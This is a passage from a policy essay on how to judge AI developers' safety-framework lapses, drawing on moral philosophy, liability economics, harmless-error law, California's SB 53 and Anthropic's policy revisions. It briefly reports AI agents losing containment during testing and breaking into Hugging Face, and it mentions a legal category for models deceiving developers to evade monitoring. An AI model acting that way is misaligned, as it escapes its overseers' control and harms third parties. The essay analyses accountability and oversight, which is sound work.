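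One response is to judge both companies only by how careless they were. Nagel saw that it would be hard to discount only luck in outcomes, because luck also affects the situations people face and their characters. Executives at a third company might have been just as willing to skip the test but never had a launch date under threat. If luck cannot make Alder worse than Birch, perhaps it cannot make Birch worse than the third company either, and continuing this reasoning soon leaves little to blame anyone for. Nagel did not think the problem had a satisfying solution.

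Michael Zimmerman denies that outcomes affect how much blame people deserve. He separates how much someone is to blame from how many things they are to blame for. On his view, Alder is to blame for more things than Birch, including the deaths, but it is not more to blame, so Birch's safe outcome does not make it any less to blame. By the same reasoning, if Birch's lapse was trivial given what Birch knew, then so was Alder's. A developer that calls its own lapse minor should therefore be willing to say the same of an identical lapse that ended in disaster.

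Tony Honoré, a legal philosopher, defended the opposite view. He argued that because people take credit for successes that depend partly on luck, they should also accept responsibility for failures that do. Birch's executives would have taken the profits and the praise if their untested model had succeeded. Alder's executives took the same risk with a bad outcome, and they cannot disown it. Students in a philosophy class made a related suggestion, recorded in Pomona College course notes, that what people succeed in doing determines what they are guilty of, so equally wicked people can be guilty of different things.

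Susan Wolf takes a position between these two. She thinks two equally careless drivers deserve equal blame from others, but the one who killed a child ought to take it harder, and we would think less of him if he didn't. For the companies, this suggests separating what they owe victims from whether they are fit to build the next model. Alder owes compensation and an apology to the people it hurt, while Birch has no victims. But a regulator deciding whether to trust either company again should worry about both equally, unless the disaster reveals something new about how Alder made its decision.

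These philosophers would all find Birch at fault, though they disagree about whether Alder is worse. Anyone who excused Birch completely would have to hold that carelessness is no fault unless it causes harm, which would also excuse a drunk driver who gets home safely. Outcome bias may partly explain why people tend to excuse those whose carelessness causes no harm.

### Punishment as a lottery

Even if Alder and Birch deserve equal blame, there may be a reason to punish only Alder. David Lewis looked for such a reason in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). He imagined two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. One kills and the other misses, and courts punish the killer far more severely. Lewis found it hard to explain why, since the one who missed is just as wicked and perhaps just as dangerous.

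He suggested that the practice works like a lottery. If a court convicted both men of the attempt and then made them draw straws, with a severe sentence for whoever drew the short one, this might be fair, because both would face the same risk. The existing system does much the same, except that the path of the bullet replaces the straw. It also matches the punishment to the crime in an unusual way, since a man who gives his victim a one in three chance of dying faces a one in three chance of the severe sentence himself.

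The obvious objection is that equal risks can still lead to unequal treatment. Pomona College's *Punishment lottery*, another set of course notes, says that the loser suffers extra punishment that an equally guilty winner escapes. The notes describe Lewis as "of two minds" about this. A student quoted in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019) added that Lewis had shown at most that a lottery is acceptable, not why anyone should want one. Deterrence might be a reason, but lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare treat it as an open empirical question whether a small chance of a severe sentence deters people better than a near-certain moderate one.

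Lewis was writing about people who try to kill, whereas AI developers that skip tests do not want a disaster. Birch could still use his idea to argue that it accepted the same risk of ruin as Alder and should be allowed to benefit from its good luck, which is a better argument than "nothing happened". This argument works only if the risk of ruin fairly matches the risk to the public. For a large enough disaster it doesn't, because no company could pay for the damage.

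### The people who were never harmed

Alder and Birch also exposed other people to danger. Suppose hospitals treating ten million patients relied on software that Birch's model could have attacked. Birch may have wronged those patients even if none of them was harmed.

John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), argues that imposing a risk can wrong someone who never suffers the harm. People need a range of acceptable options to lead their own lives, and a risk can take safe options away. He compares this to hiding a trap on a path. A walker who happens to step over the trap has still lost the safe walk the path used to offer. Similarly, Birch's patients lost the option of safe treatment, whether or not a criminal ever arrived.

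Thomas Rowe criticises views of this kind in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* (2021). He argues that something harms people only if it interferes with their interests, which a bare risk does not do. Unlike a trap, which changes the path it is set on, a risk of one in 10,000 may only measure what people do not know. If no criminal was ever going to find the fault in Birch's model, the patients' treatment was safe all along, and only someone with incomplete information would have called it risky.

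Oberdiek can answer that people always choose with incomplete information, so the risks that matter to their plans are the ones the evidence supports. Birch's critics can also drop the claim that it harmed the patients and still argue that it wronged them. A stranger who sleeps in an empty house and leaves everything as it was has harmed nobody, but the owner still has a complaint. Rowe's objection leaves room for a similar complaint against Birch, which gambled with the patients' safety for its own benefit without asking them.

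A right against all risk would be absurd, because anyone who drives to work endangers other people. A plausible version would allow risks that are taken with reasonable care and bring enough benefit to the people exposed to them. Birch fails that test if a careful developer would have run the missing check. A developer that forgets to retest a small, old model probably passes, because it has hardly changed anyone's options. So on Oberdiek's view, the seriousness of a lapse depends on the risk it imposed. Alder wronged its ten million in the same way as Birch did, and also harmed some of them.

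### Penalties for acts and penalties for harm

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compares two ways of enforcing safety. The state can penalise a dangerous act, as it does with a speeding fine, or wait and penalise harm, as courts do when they make a driver pay for a crash.

Penalties for harm have two advantages. The state does not need to know which precautions are worth their cost, because a firm that has to pay for all the damage it causes will work that out, and it usually understands its own product better than an inspector does. The state also saves the expense of pursuing firms that never hurt anyone. This gives Birch a respectable economic defence. If both companies knew that they would pay in full for a disaster, they already had the right incentive when they decided, and fining Birch afterwards does not improve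 it.

The defence fails if a disaster would cost more than the firm owns. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article of that name. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 billion in harm, and a $10 million precaution would remove the risk. The firm has $50 billion in assets and cannot lose more than that.

| What skipping the precaution costs | Calculation | Average cost |
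|---|---|---|
| Harm to everyone | 0.01% × $500 billion | $50 million |
| Liability, up to the firm's assets | 0.01% × $50 billion | $5 million |
| Liability plus a $1 million fine, with even odds of detection | $5 million + (50% × $1 million) | $5.5 million |
| Liability plus a $10 million fine, with even odds of detection | $5 million + (50% × $10 million) | $10 million |
| Liability plus a $90 million fine, with even odds of detection | $5 million + (50% × $90 million) | $50 million |

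Suppose a firm can spend $10 million on a precaution that prevents an average of $50 million in harm. The precaution is worthwhile, but the firm expects to pay only $5 million in damages without it, because it can't pay more than its assets. Liability alone would lead the firm to take such a precaution only if it cost less than $5 million, although the public would gain from any that cost less than $50 million. The firm would need assets of more than $100 billion before the $10 million precaution cost it less than the expected damages.

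A $1 million fine would not change the firm's decision even if detection were certain. With even odds of detection, the fine has to exceed $10 million to change the decision, and a fine of $90 million would make the firm bear the full average harm. The firm could pay $90 million, which is less than 0.2% of its assets. A penalty for the act can be much smaller than a penalty for the harm because the state can collect it every time it detects the act, not only in the one case in 10,000 that ends in disaster.

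Lapses are hard to detect when no harm follows, because there are no victims to complain. In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is accurate, someone who relied on the company's public statements would have known of about a third of them. Not all of these incidents involved broken promises, but broken promises that harm nobody are unlikely to be easier for outsiders to detect.

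Executives also have motives the table leaves out. They may care about strangers' lives, and they could die in the disaster themselves. Reputation matters less than it might seem to, because the $50 billion already includes the loss of everything the company owns. Compulsory insurance could in principle close the gap, since an insurer would charge more to firms that skipped tests, but few insurers could cover $500 billion.

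One weakness of penalising acts is that somebody has to choose the right ones. If the $10 million precaution did nothing, a rule requiring it would waste the money. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell wrote that liability works better when firms know more about their risks than regulators do, and that regulation works better when firms could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. AI developers know much more about their risks than regulators do, which favours liability, but some of the disasters they worry about would exceed their assets or be hard to trace to them, which favours regulation. Shavell concluded that societies often need both.

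This reasoning does not support heavy fines for every missed deadline. If a three-day delay adds a one in ten million chance of the same disaster, the average harm is $50,000, and a 50% chance of detection makes the right fine about $100,000. A developer that can prove its lapse added almost no risk should pay almost nothing, as the minimal-risk claim suggests, but the amount should be the same whether or not harm followed.

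### Errors that courts overlook

Courts often accept the argument that a procedural mistake made no difference. Under the harmless-error rule, American appeal courts disregard errors that did not affect the parties' "substantial rights". Suppose a trial judge wrongly lets the jury read a letter, but five witnesses and a video prove the same fact. The appeal court will probably let the verdict stand, because a new trial would be expensive and would end the same way.

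The rule's effect depends heavily on which side must prove whether the error did harm. In *Chapman v. California* (1967), a prosecutor had violated the US Constitution by telling the jury to draw conclusions from the defendants' refusal to testify. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution must show beyond a reasonable doubt that such an error did not contribute to the verdict, and it reversed the convictions. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a case about veterans' benefits, the court held that the person challenging a government agency's decision must normally show that the error did harm. American courts consider a few errors, such as having a biased judge, so basic that they reverse the verdict without asking whether the error changed it.

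England has a broader rule for challenges to public authorities. Under section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which Parliament added in 2015, the High Court must refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the error. The court can disregard this rule for reasons of exceptional public interest. Before 2015, judges tended to require something closer to certainty before refusing a remedy on this ground.

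These rules support the claim that following the procedure would have made no difference, not the broader claim that all went well. If a council grants planning permission without consulting the neighbours, a judge asks whether consulting them might have changed the decision, even if the building has stood safely ever since.

In *John v Rees*, a 1969 English case about a dispute within a local Labour Party in Wales, the judge, Robert Megarry, answered the argument that a hearing is pointless when the outcome is obvious. He said the law is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not", and of unanswerable charges that were eventually answered. He added that people resent a decision against them that they had no chance to influence. That concern about resentment does not carry over to a skipped test on an AI model, but the warning about obvious answers still applies to the developer,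 whose staff may be sure of a result because they have not yet looked for evidence against it.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court explained why some procedures must come before a decision. The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State after studying its environmental effects, and local groups argued that the study was inadequate. The court said that the law on environmental review gives detailed information to the agency before it decides, and to the public. Without that information, the agency might discover serious effects only after resources had been committed "or the die otherwise cast". The law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so an agency may approve a damaging project if it has studied the damage properly. The local groups lost, partly because the court found that the law did not require an analysis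 of the worst case.

The Supreme Court has since brought environmental review closer to the harmless-error rule. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a Utah railway, it said that courts need not cancel an approval over a flawed study unless there is reason to believe that a better study might have led the agency to refuse. An agency can therefore argue that a flaw made no difference, even under the law that most clearly requires evidence before a decision.

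AI evaluations serve the same two purposes as the review in *Robertson*, so a developer that skips an evaluation makes an uninformed decision, even if it is wise. The legal rules also show that it can be reasonable to let a decision stand after a procedural error. If a missing test could not have changed anything, it would be wasteful to withdraw a useful model just because the test is missing.

An appeal court has the trial record, including the evidence and arguments on both sides, so it can estimate what a jury would have done without one improper letter. When a developer skips an evaluation, the record lacks the results that would help show whether skipping it mattered. Appeal judges are also independent, whereas a developer that claims its lapse made no difference is usually judging its own error. *Chapman* suggests a fairer arrangement, in which the developer has to prove that the lapse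 could not have mattered, because it made the error and holds most of the evidence.

The consequences also differ. Courts use these rules to decide whether to repeat a trial or cancel a decision, not whether the person who made the error deserves a penalty. An appeal court can uphold a conviction while the prosecutor faces discipline for misconduct. Similarly, Birch might keep its model on the market and still pay a fine. If a court finds that an error mattered, it can usually order a new trial, but it cannot recall published model weights.

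### What California penalises

California's SB 53 comes closest to a direct legal answer for AI developers. The law, reproduced in the policy database AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A developer that violates its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, whether or not harm followed. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. If both companies' frameworks promised the test, Birch would have broken its duty under this law as fully as Alder.

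The size of the penalty depends on "the severity of the violation", which the law does not define. This refers to the violation, not its consequences, so a court could look mainly at how much risk the lapse added and whether it was deliberate. It could also treat the deaths that followed Alder's lapse as a sign of severity. Either way, a developer can argue for a smaller penalty by claiming that the lapse added minimal risk. The law sets no minimum penalty, so a court could reduce the penalty for a harmless three-day delay to almost nothing.

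Publishing late can itself violate the law, which requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. In 2025, Google could argue that nobody had set a date for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, but a developer covered by the law could not make that argument now.

SB 53 also limits what a developer may say in its own defence. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from making them about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements are exempt if they are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that announces that a lapse posed "minimal risk" therefore needs reasonable grounds as well as sincere belief.

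By contrast, most of the reporting rules depend on harm. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Alder would have to report its disaster, but Birch would probably have nothing to report. The state said that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

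Legislators had considered a stricter version of the law. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the worked example, the original maximum would have raised the firm's average cost of skipping the precaution to $10 million, the same as the cost of taking it. Under the reduced maximum, skipping is much cheaper unless a court counts one missing test as many violations, and the law does not explain how to count them.

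A defender of the law could reply that deterrence is not its main purpose. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, by trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. A small penalty may be enough to make companies publish for that purpose. But reporting rules triggered by harm serve this aim poorly, because near misses are also evidence and are much more common than disasters. Developers also write the rules that bind them, so a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

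California does not appear to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, although a watchdog group has accused OpenAI of several violations, which the company denies. The state's one major lawsuit against a developer over AI safety came after real damage. California opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so it would need to prove 400 violations to get $1 million from either. It also wants the court to order an end to the alleged practices and the surrender of any profits from them, which could cost OpenAI far more.

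Although the break-in prompted the lawsuit, much of the state's argument concerns what OpenAI did beforehand. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. The alleged conduct would have been the same if the agents had never reached Hugging Face. The state also objects that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. People bear that cost even if no model ever attacks them, so this practical form of Oberdiek's argument does not depend on whether a risk is itself a harm.

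In August 2026, OpenAI asked for more rules on companies' conduct, calling on California to require them to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned in the same article that such duties could protect large developers from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might be needed anyway. California's Attorney General and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow down AI development and manage its risks better (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

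## Whether credibility depends on keeping low-stakes steps

Most people who depend on a developer's safety framework cannot fine or sue the developer. They can only decide how much to rely on its promises. For instance, a hospital that builds its records system around a model would want to know whether the developer would withdraw the model after a bad test result, even at a large loss. A framework is credible to the extent that outsiders have reason to expect the developer to follow it when doing so is expensive.

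Reputation is what people believe about a developer, and a developer can work to improve it. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) analyses games with several rounds, in which players may try early on to seem tough or benevolent because the impression will benefit them later. A developer could likewise file every report on time while little depends on it. Credibility also differs from the quality of the rules, since everyone might believe a promise to run a useless test.

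A missed deadline that endangers nobody may therefore hurt a developer's reputation without showing outsiders much about its credibility. Economists have studied the similar problem of how much people can learn from a partner's behaviour while little is at stake.

### Patient cheats

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Suppose an adviser may be a friend or a secret enemy, and the listener finds out after each piece of advice whether it was true. The reasoning then goes as follows:

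1. A friend always tells the truth, so a single lie exposes an enemy.
2. An enemy who lies about something small gains little and loses all his future influence.
3. He therefore tends to give good advice on small matters, which makes him look like a friend.
4. He lies when a matter is so important that the gain exceeds the value of his remaining influence.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that people in such models typically build trust early, then destroy it by exploiting it.

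Suppose an opportunistic developer has promised to take ten low-stakes steps, each with a burden of 1, and then halt training, which has a burden of 100. If it skips any of the ten steps, outsiders will notice and send an inspector, who will enforce the halt. Skipping all ten would therefore leave it with a burden of 100, while taking all ten and then ignoring the halt would leave it with a burden of only 10. A reliable developer would also take all ten, so outsiders cannot tell from those steps which kind of developer they are dealing with.

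In this model, only an enemy breaks its commitments, so a missed deadline makes a developer look like an enemy. But a calculating enemy is unlikely to give up its influence to save three days. A developer that misses an easy deadline is more likely to be careless, overworked or unconvinced that the rule matters.

### Partners who start small

Low-stakes dealings are more useful in Joel Watson's work. In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) modelled two partners who are unsure of each other's intentions. They jointly set the stakes over time, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. They start small and raise the stakes as they learn about each other. In a related paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson studied the most efficient arrangements of this kind, in which good and bad partners reveal themselves quickly and two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic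 they were at first.

A bad partner betrays early if waiting is worth less than betraying now. In a simplified example, betrayal gains the bad partner 10 today, and the relationship has a 20% chance of ending before the next round. If betrayal would gain 11 in the next round, waiting is worth 8.8 on average (80% of 11), so the bad partner betrays now and the other partner loses little. If it would gain 100, waiting is worth 80, so the bad partner behaves well for another round. Low stakes therefore screen out bad partners only if the stakes rise gradually.

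Experiments give some support to gradual increases. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had people play two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players gain from cooperating but each is tempted to betray. They assumed that only some people cooperate on principle, and only if their partner is likely enough to do the same. Under that assumption, raising the stakes in the second round can encourage cooperation, provided the increase is not too large. *One Step at a Time* (2020) compared groups whose members all had to contribute for a project to succeed. Groups whose stakes rose slowly coordinated better at high stakes than groups that started high or jumped from low to high. This is weaker evidence here because the experiment tested whether people could coordinate, not whether they would resist a temptation to cheat.

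On Watson's account, a missed deadline provides useful information about a developer while little is at stake. A government might then refuse to let the developer certify a more dangerous model itself until the developer has kept its smaller promises for a while. But the stakes in safety frameworks can jump from finishing a test on time to halting a training run worth billions. An opportunistic developer could easily keep its small promises until that jump and then break the large one. Frameworks would screen developers better if they included steps with intermediate stakes, such as a fixed two-week delay to a launch after a failed check.

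Reputation may also stop working when the stakes are highest. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction*, an analysis of a three-round relationship, notes that an agent stops caring about its reputation if the future matters too little compared with today's stakes. A developer that expected one model to decide the race might reason this way.

### When the lapse is a mistake

In both models, betrayal is a choice, but a developer can also miss a deadline because somebody misread a calendar. Suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic. Suppose also that reliable developers miss 4% of low-stakes deadlines by mistake, and opportunistic ones miss 8% because they take less care. One missed deadline lowers the chance that the developer is reliable from 50% to 33%. Ten deadlines met in a row would raise it from 50% to only about 60%.

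With other numbers, a lapse could even be evidence that a developer is reliable. If opportunists are patient enough to miss only 2% of low-stakes deadlines, one lapse raises the chance that the developer is reliable to 67%. Outsiders could then worry less about its motives but would still have reason to doubt its competence.

The models also depend on the other party seeing a betrayal when it happens. Outsiders rarely see a developer's lapses unless the developer reports them, as Anthropic did in its 2024 self-review. If outsiders treated every reported lapse as proof of bad faith, developers would learn to stop reporting them.

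### The case for strict adherence

Outsiders can easily check whether a developer followed a clear rule, such as a three-month deadline. The Mythos Preview dispute, by contrast, depended on the meaning of "public deployment", which was undefined. Outsiders also cannot see why a developer departed from a rule. A team that postponed a test to improve it can give the same explanation as one that postponed it to protect a launch.

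The people who grant exceptions often gain from them. Suppose staff propose 100 exceptions, of which 20 are good because they would improve safety and 80 are bad because they would only save time or money. Managers with a launch to protect approve 18 of the good ones and 40 of the bad ones, so 69% of the exceptions they grant are bad. An outsider who knows only that these managers granted an exception should assume it was probably a bad one. An independent reviewer might approve 16 good ones and 8 bad ones, which would lower the bad share to a third.

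In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi applies this worry to Anthropic's current policy, which relies heavily on "strong arguments" that a risk is contained. He asks who decides whether an argument is strong, and presumes that Anthropic would judge its own arguments. He points out that even readers who trust Anthropic to do so may not trust every competitor that copies the policy.

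Enforcing a step strictly does little harm when the step is easy to complete. A developer that never allows exceptions to a three-month deadline loses, at most, a few better tests that it could have run with more time.

### The case for flexibility

Some steps are badly designed, and a developer that follows them anyway may waste effort or reduce safety. Karnofsky makes the fullest case for flexibility in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, drawing on his work inside Anthropic. He wants policies to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain". Otherwise, he fears, staff will follow the wording of the rules but ignore their purpose, and people will turn against safety policies in general.

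Karnofsky thinks demanding rules sometimes work. Anthropic's old policy required strong protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. He believes the company would not have achieved its current protection without that requirement, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He concludes that rules work best when they set ambitious but achievable goals.

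Karnofsky thought the goals for more capable models were not achievable. People generally took the old policy to mean that once models crossed certain thresholds, Anthropic would have to protect them from theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as severely.

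This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, and Karnofsky expected such a declaration to bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and also felt pressure to say that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he expected the pressure to grow.

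Karnofsky's account is valuable because he worked on the policy and admits a weakness in his employer's incentives. But it supports more than one remedy. Anthropic weakened the consequences of crossing a threshold, which makes it easier to be honest about whether a model has crossed it. It could instead have kept the consequences and let outside testers make that judgment. Karnofsky replies that suitable reviewers are hard to find and that the company would have little recourse against an unreasonable one. He also rejects the consequences themselves, because he thinks a pause by one company could do more harm than good.

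His argument is also mainly about promises that are hard to keep. A routine test due on Friday puts little pressure on anyone to deny that a model is dangerous, though the deadline may lead to a rushed test. The argument is a reason to make fewer promises that would require the company to stop work, but it gives much less support to treating easy steps casually.

A developer can also gain trust by admitting that it will depart from a procedure. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, study players who become known for doing what they announce rather than for always taking the same action. Each time, the player privately learns something about the payoffs and then announces what it intends to do. A developer could build this kind of reputation by announcing that it will test five days late and then doing exactly that. It would need to announce unwelcome changes as well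 as flattering ones.

### Changing the promise instead of breaking it

A developer that no longer wants to keep a promise can also revise it. If it removes a required pause from its framework on Monday, it breaks no rule by not pausing on Tuesday, but the result for the public is the same as if it had. Outsiders therefore have to judge both whether the developer will obey a rule and how long the rule will last. If a developer would obey a rule 95% of the time but has a 40% chance of dropping it before it matters, there is only a 57% chance that the developer will do what it originally promised.

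The best-known revision is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests left a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could not show whether a model was safe or dangerous, so it could not make a strong public case for action. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described its own highest standard of security for model files as "currently not possible" in a report. Anthropic considered defining the future safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

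In the new policy, Anthropic adds a collective action argument. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened when it wrote the policy.

The old promise was never absolute. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The 2024 version also allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Critics reply that people reasonably understood the promise as firm. One, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic's staff had never described it as depending on every other company adopting a similar policy.

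A companion post to thezvi's critique of the text, with the same title, collects the reactions. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but he wanted the company held accountable for breaking a promise. He said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objected that people make commitments so others can rely on them in unfavourable conditions. He added that Anthropic had used these commitments to recruit staff, dismiss critics and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones.

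Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He wrote that the early text and many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they should have, which showed "pretty poor judgement". He still thought the new policy was better. Thezvi, who believes Anthropic broke important promises, still thanked the company for saying so in advance. GovAI's researchers also preferred an honest revision to a commitment Anthropic would not keep.

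These positions are compatible. Anthropic may have been right to drop the promise but wrong to let people rely on it so heavily. Either way, outsiders can reasonably put less weight on its next promise. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that looser rules are worse. That is a fair way to judge whether a policy is wise, but someone deciding whether to rely on the policy also needs to know how often the company loosens its rules and in which direction other developers are moving.

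### Revisions that nobody mentions

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often developers tell readers what they have changed in their frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions from 12 developers, along with the accompanying changelogs and announcements. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who must act, when, or how firmly the rule binds them.

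xAI gave no explanation for its revisions. For the other eight revisions, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. The reader would not learn this for 64% of the 392 material changes. The figure was 30% under a more lenient standard, which credits a developer for naming the general kind of commitment that changed.

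Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 commitments that developers added also count as changes. Developers were less open about weakening a rule than about strengthening one. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from its description of how much a model would have to speed up AI research to cross a threshold, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

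Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it did not for version 3.0. Zhu found 86 material changes in that revision, of which 58 were silent under the strict standard and 27 under the lenient one. The company explained its retreat from the pause at length but did not mention, for instance, removing a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

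The main weakness of the study is that AI models made the first judgements and did the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. The models were versions of Claude, whose maker is one of the companies in the study. Their judgements agreed well on whether a change was material but less well on whether the developer had announced it. On a sample of 50 items, coding by two other Claude models gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the exact figures are uncertain but the general result seems reliable. Zhu also stresses that leaving a change out of a changelog does not prove an intention to hide it, because changelog writers may simply describe the main themes.

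A clean record is less informative when a developer revises its framework silently. An auditor who compares the developer's conduct with its current framework will find no lapse if the developer has already deleted the step it skipped. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but it does not require them to list each changed commitment. Zhu proposes that they list each change and say whether it makes the rule stronger or weaker.

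### A test for a credible departure

A developer can depart from a rule and keep most of its credibility if it meets four conditions:

- It announces the departure before the step is due, so that it cannot invent an excuse after seeing the result.
- It gives a reason that explains why following the rule would be worse.
- It sets a date on which the old rule applies again, so that an exception does not become permanent by neglect.
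- It has someone who does not gain from the departure check both the reason and the return to the rule.

A developer that delays a retest to repair faulty software could meet all four by announcing the fault and the new date before the deadline, and by asking an outside evaluator to confirm both. This takes very little effort. Anthropic had a reason for its late tests in 2024 and the delay was short, but the company disclosed it afterwards and judged the risk itself.

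Someone waiting for a better chance to cheat could meet all four conditions on low-stakes steps, so passing the test does not prove good intentions. The test does reveal a habit of making exceptions for oneself.

Anthropic's change to its security standard on 14 May 2025 is a harder case. The standard had required protection against theft of a model's files by insiders, except those who were highly sophisticated and working for a state. The new version no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider or any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision and published a marked-up copy, but it gave very little notice, making the change in the same month that it first put the standard into force.

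Anthropic argues in its changelog that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. It also argues that few employees could steal the files, so they added little to the risk. This is plausible, but it may not be the whole explanation. Karnofsky later wrote that stopping sophisticated technical employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available, which Anthropic does not mention in the changelog. The change had no end date, and the changelog cites no outside review. The change therefore meets the condition about reasons, at least in part, but does poorly on the other three.

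Version 3.0 does somewhat better. Anthropic made the change before it had declared that any model needed the safeguards it was giving up. Karnofsky had argued against waiting until the last moment, because that would have suggested to other developers that they could drop a promise as soon as it became inconvenient. Staff could see early discussions by January 2025, according to Thomas, but the public got the new policy on the day it took effect, which Anthropic's rules allow. The company explained its reasons for the main change in detail but left many smaller changes unexplained.

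The revision has no expiry date. Anthropic's board had to approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a real but internal check. The annual outside review covers whether Anthropic follows its policy, but not whether the company had good reason to change it. Anthropic could have published a draft a month earlier, asked an outside body to assess the case for dropping the pause, and set a date to reconsider the decision if regulation or its competitors' safeguards improved.

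## Whether lapses at one release predict lapses at costly thresholds

Outsiders cannot watch an AI company decide whether to halt an expensive training run, so they look for clues in how it handles smaller promises. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that getting "the easy stuff right" predicts getting "the hard stuff right".

The author cares little about the late document itself and worries more about a company that cannot "create and follow a checklist", because a later checklist might include shutting a system down. Some people also hope to use a series of increasingly capable AI systems to do alignment research with little human supervision. The few supervisors would be under at least as much time pressure as Anthropic's staff were, and would face much harder questions than whether sharing a model with partners counts as public deployment.

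The post offers no data for this prediction. Whether it holds depends on why companies miss easy steps.

### Disorganised developers and selective ones

Some developers miss steps because their processes are weak. Perhaps nobody keeps a list of deadlines, or the person who kept it has left. The same weakness would probably cause lapses at a costly threshold, where staff have to run the right test, recognize a serious result and tell someone who can stop the work. Before OpenAI's July 2026 incident, staff saw warnings but did not pass them all on.

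Other developers prioritize steps by their stakes, so they put their best people on the tests that could reveal a catastrophe and fall behind on paperwork. Their late paperwork need not predict lapses in those tests. A hospital might file its parking accounts late every year and never miss a check on a patient's medicine.

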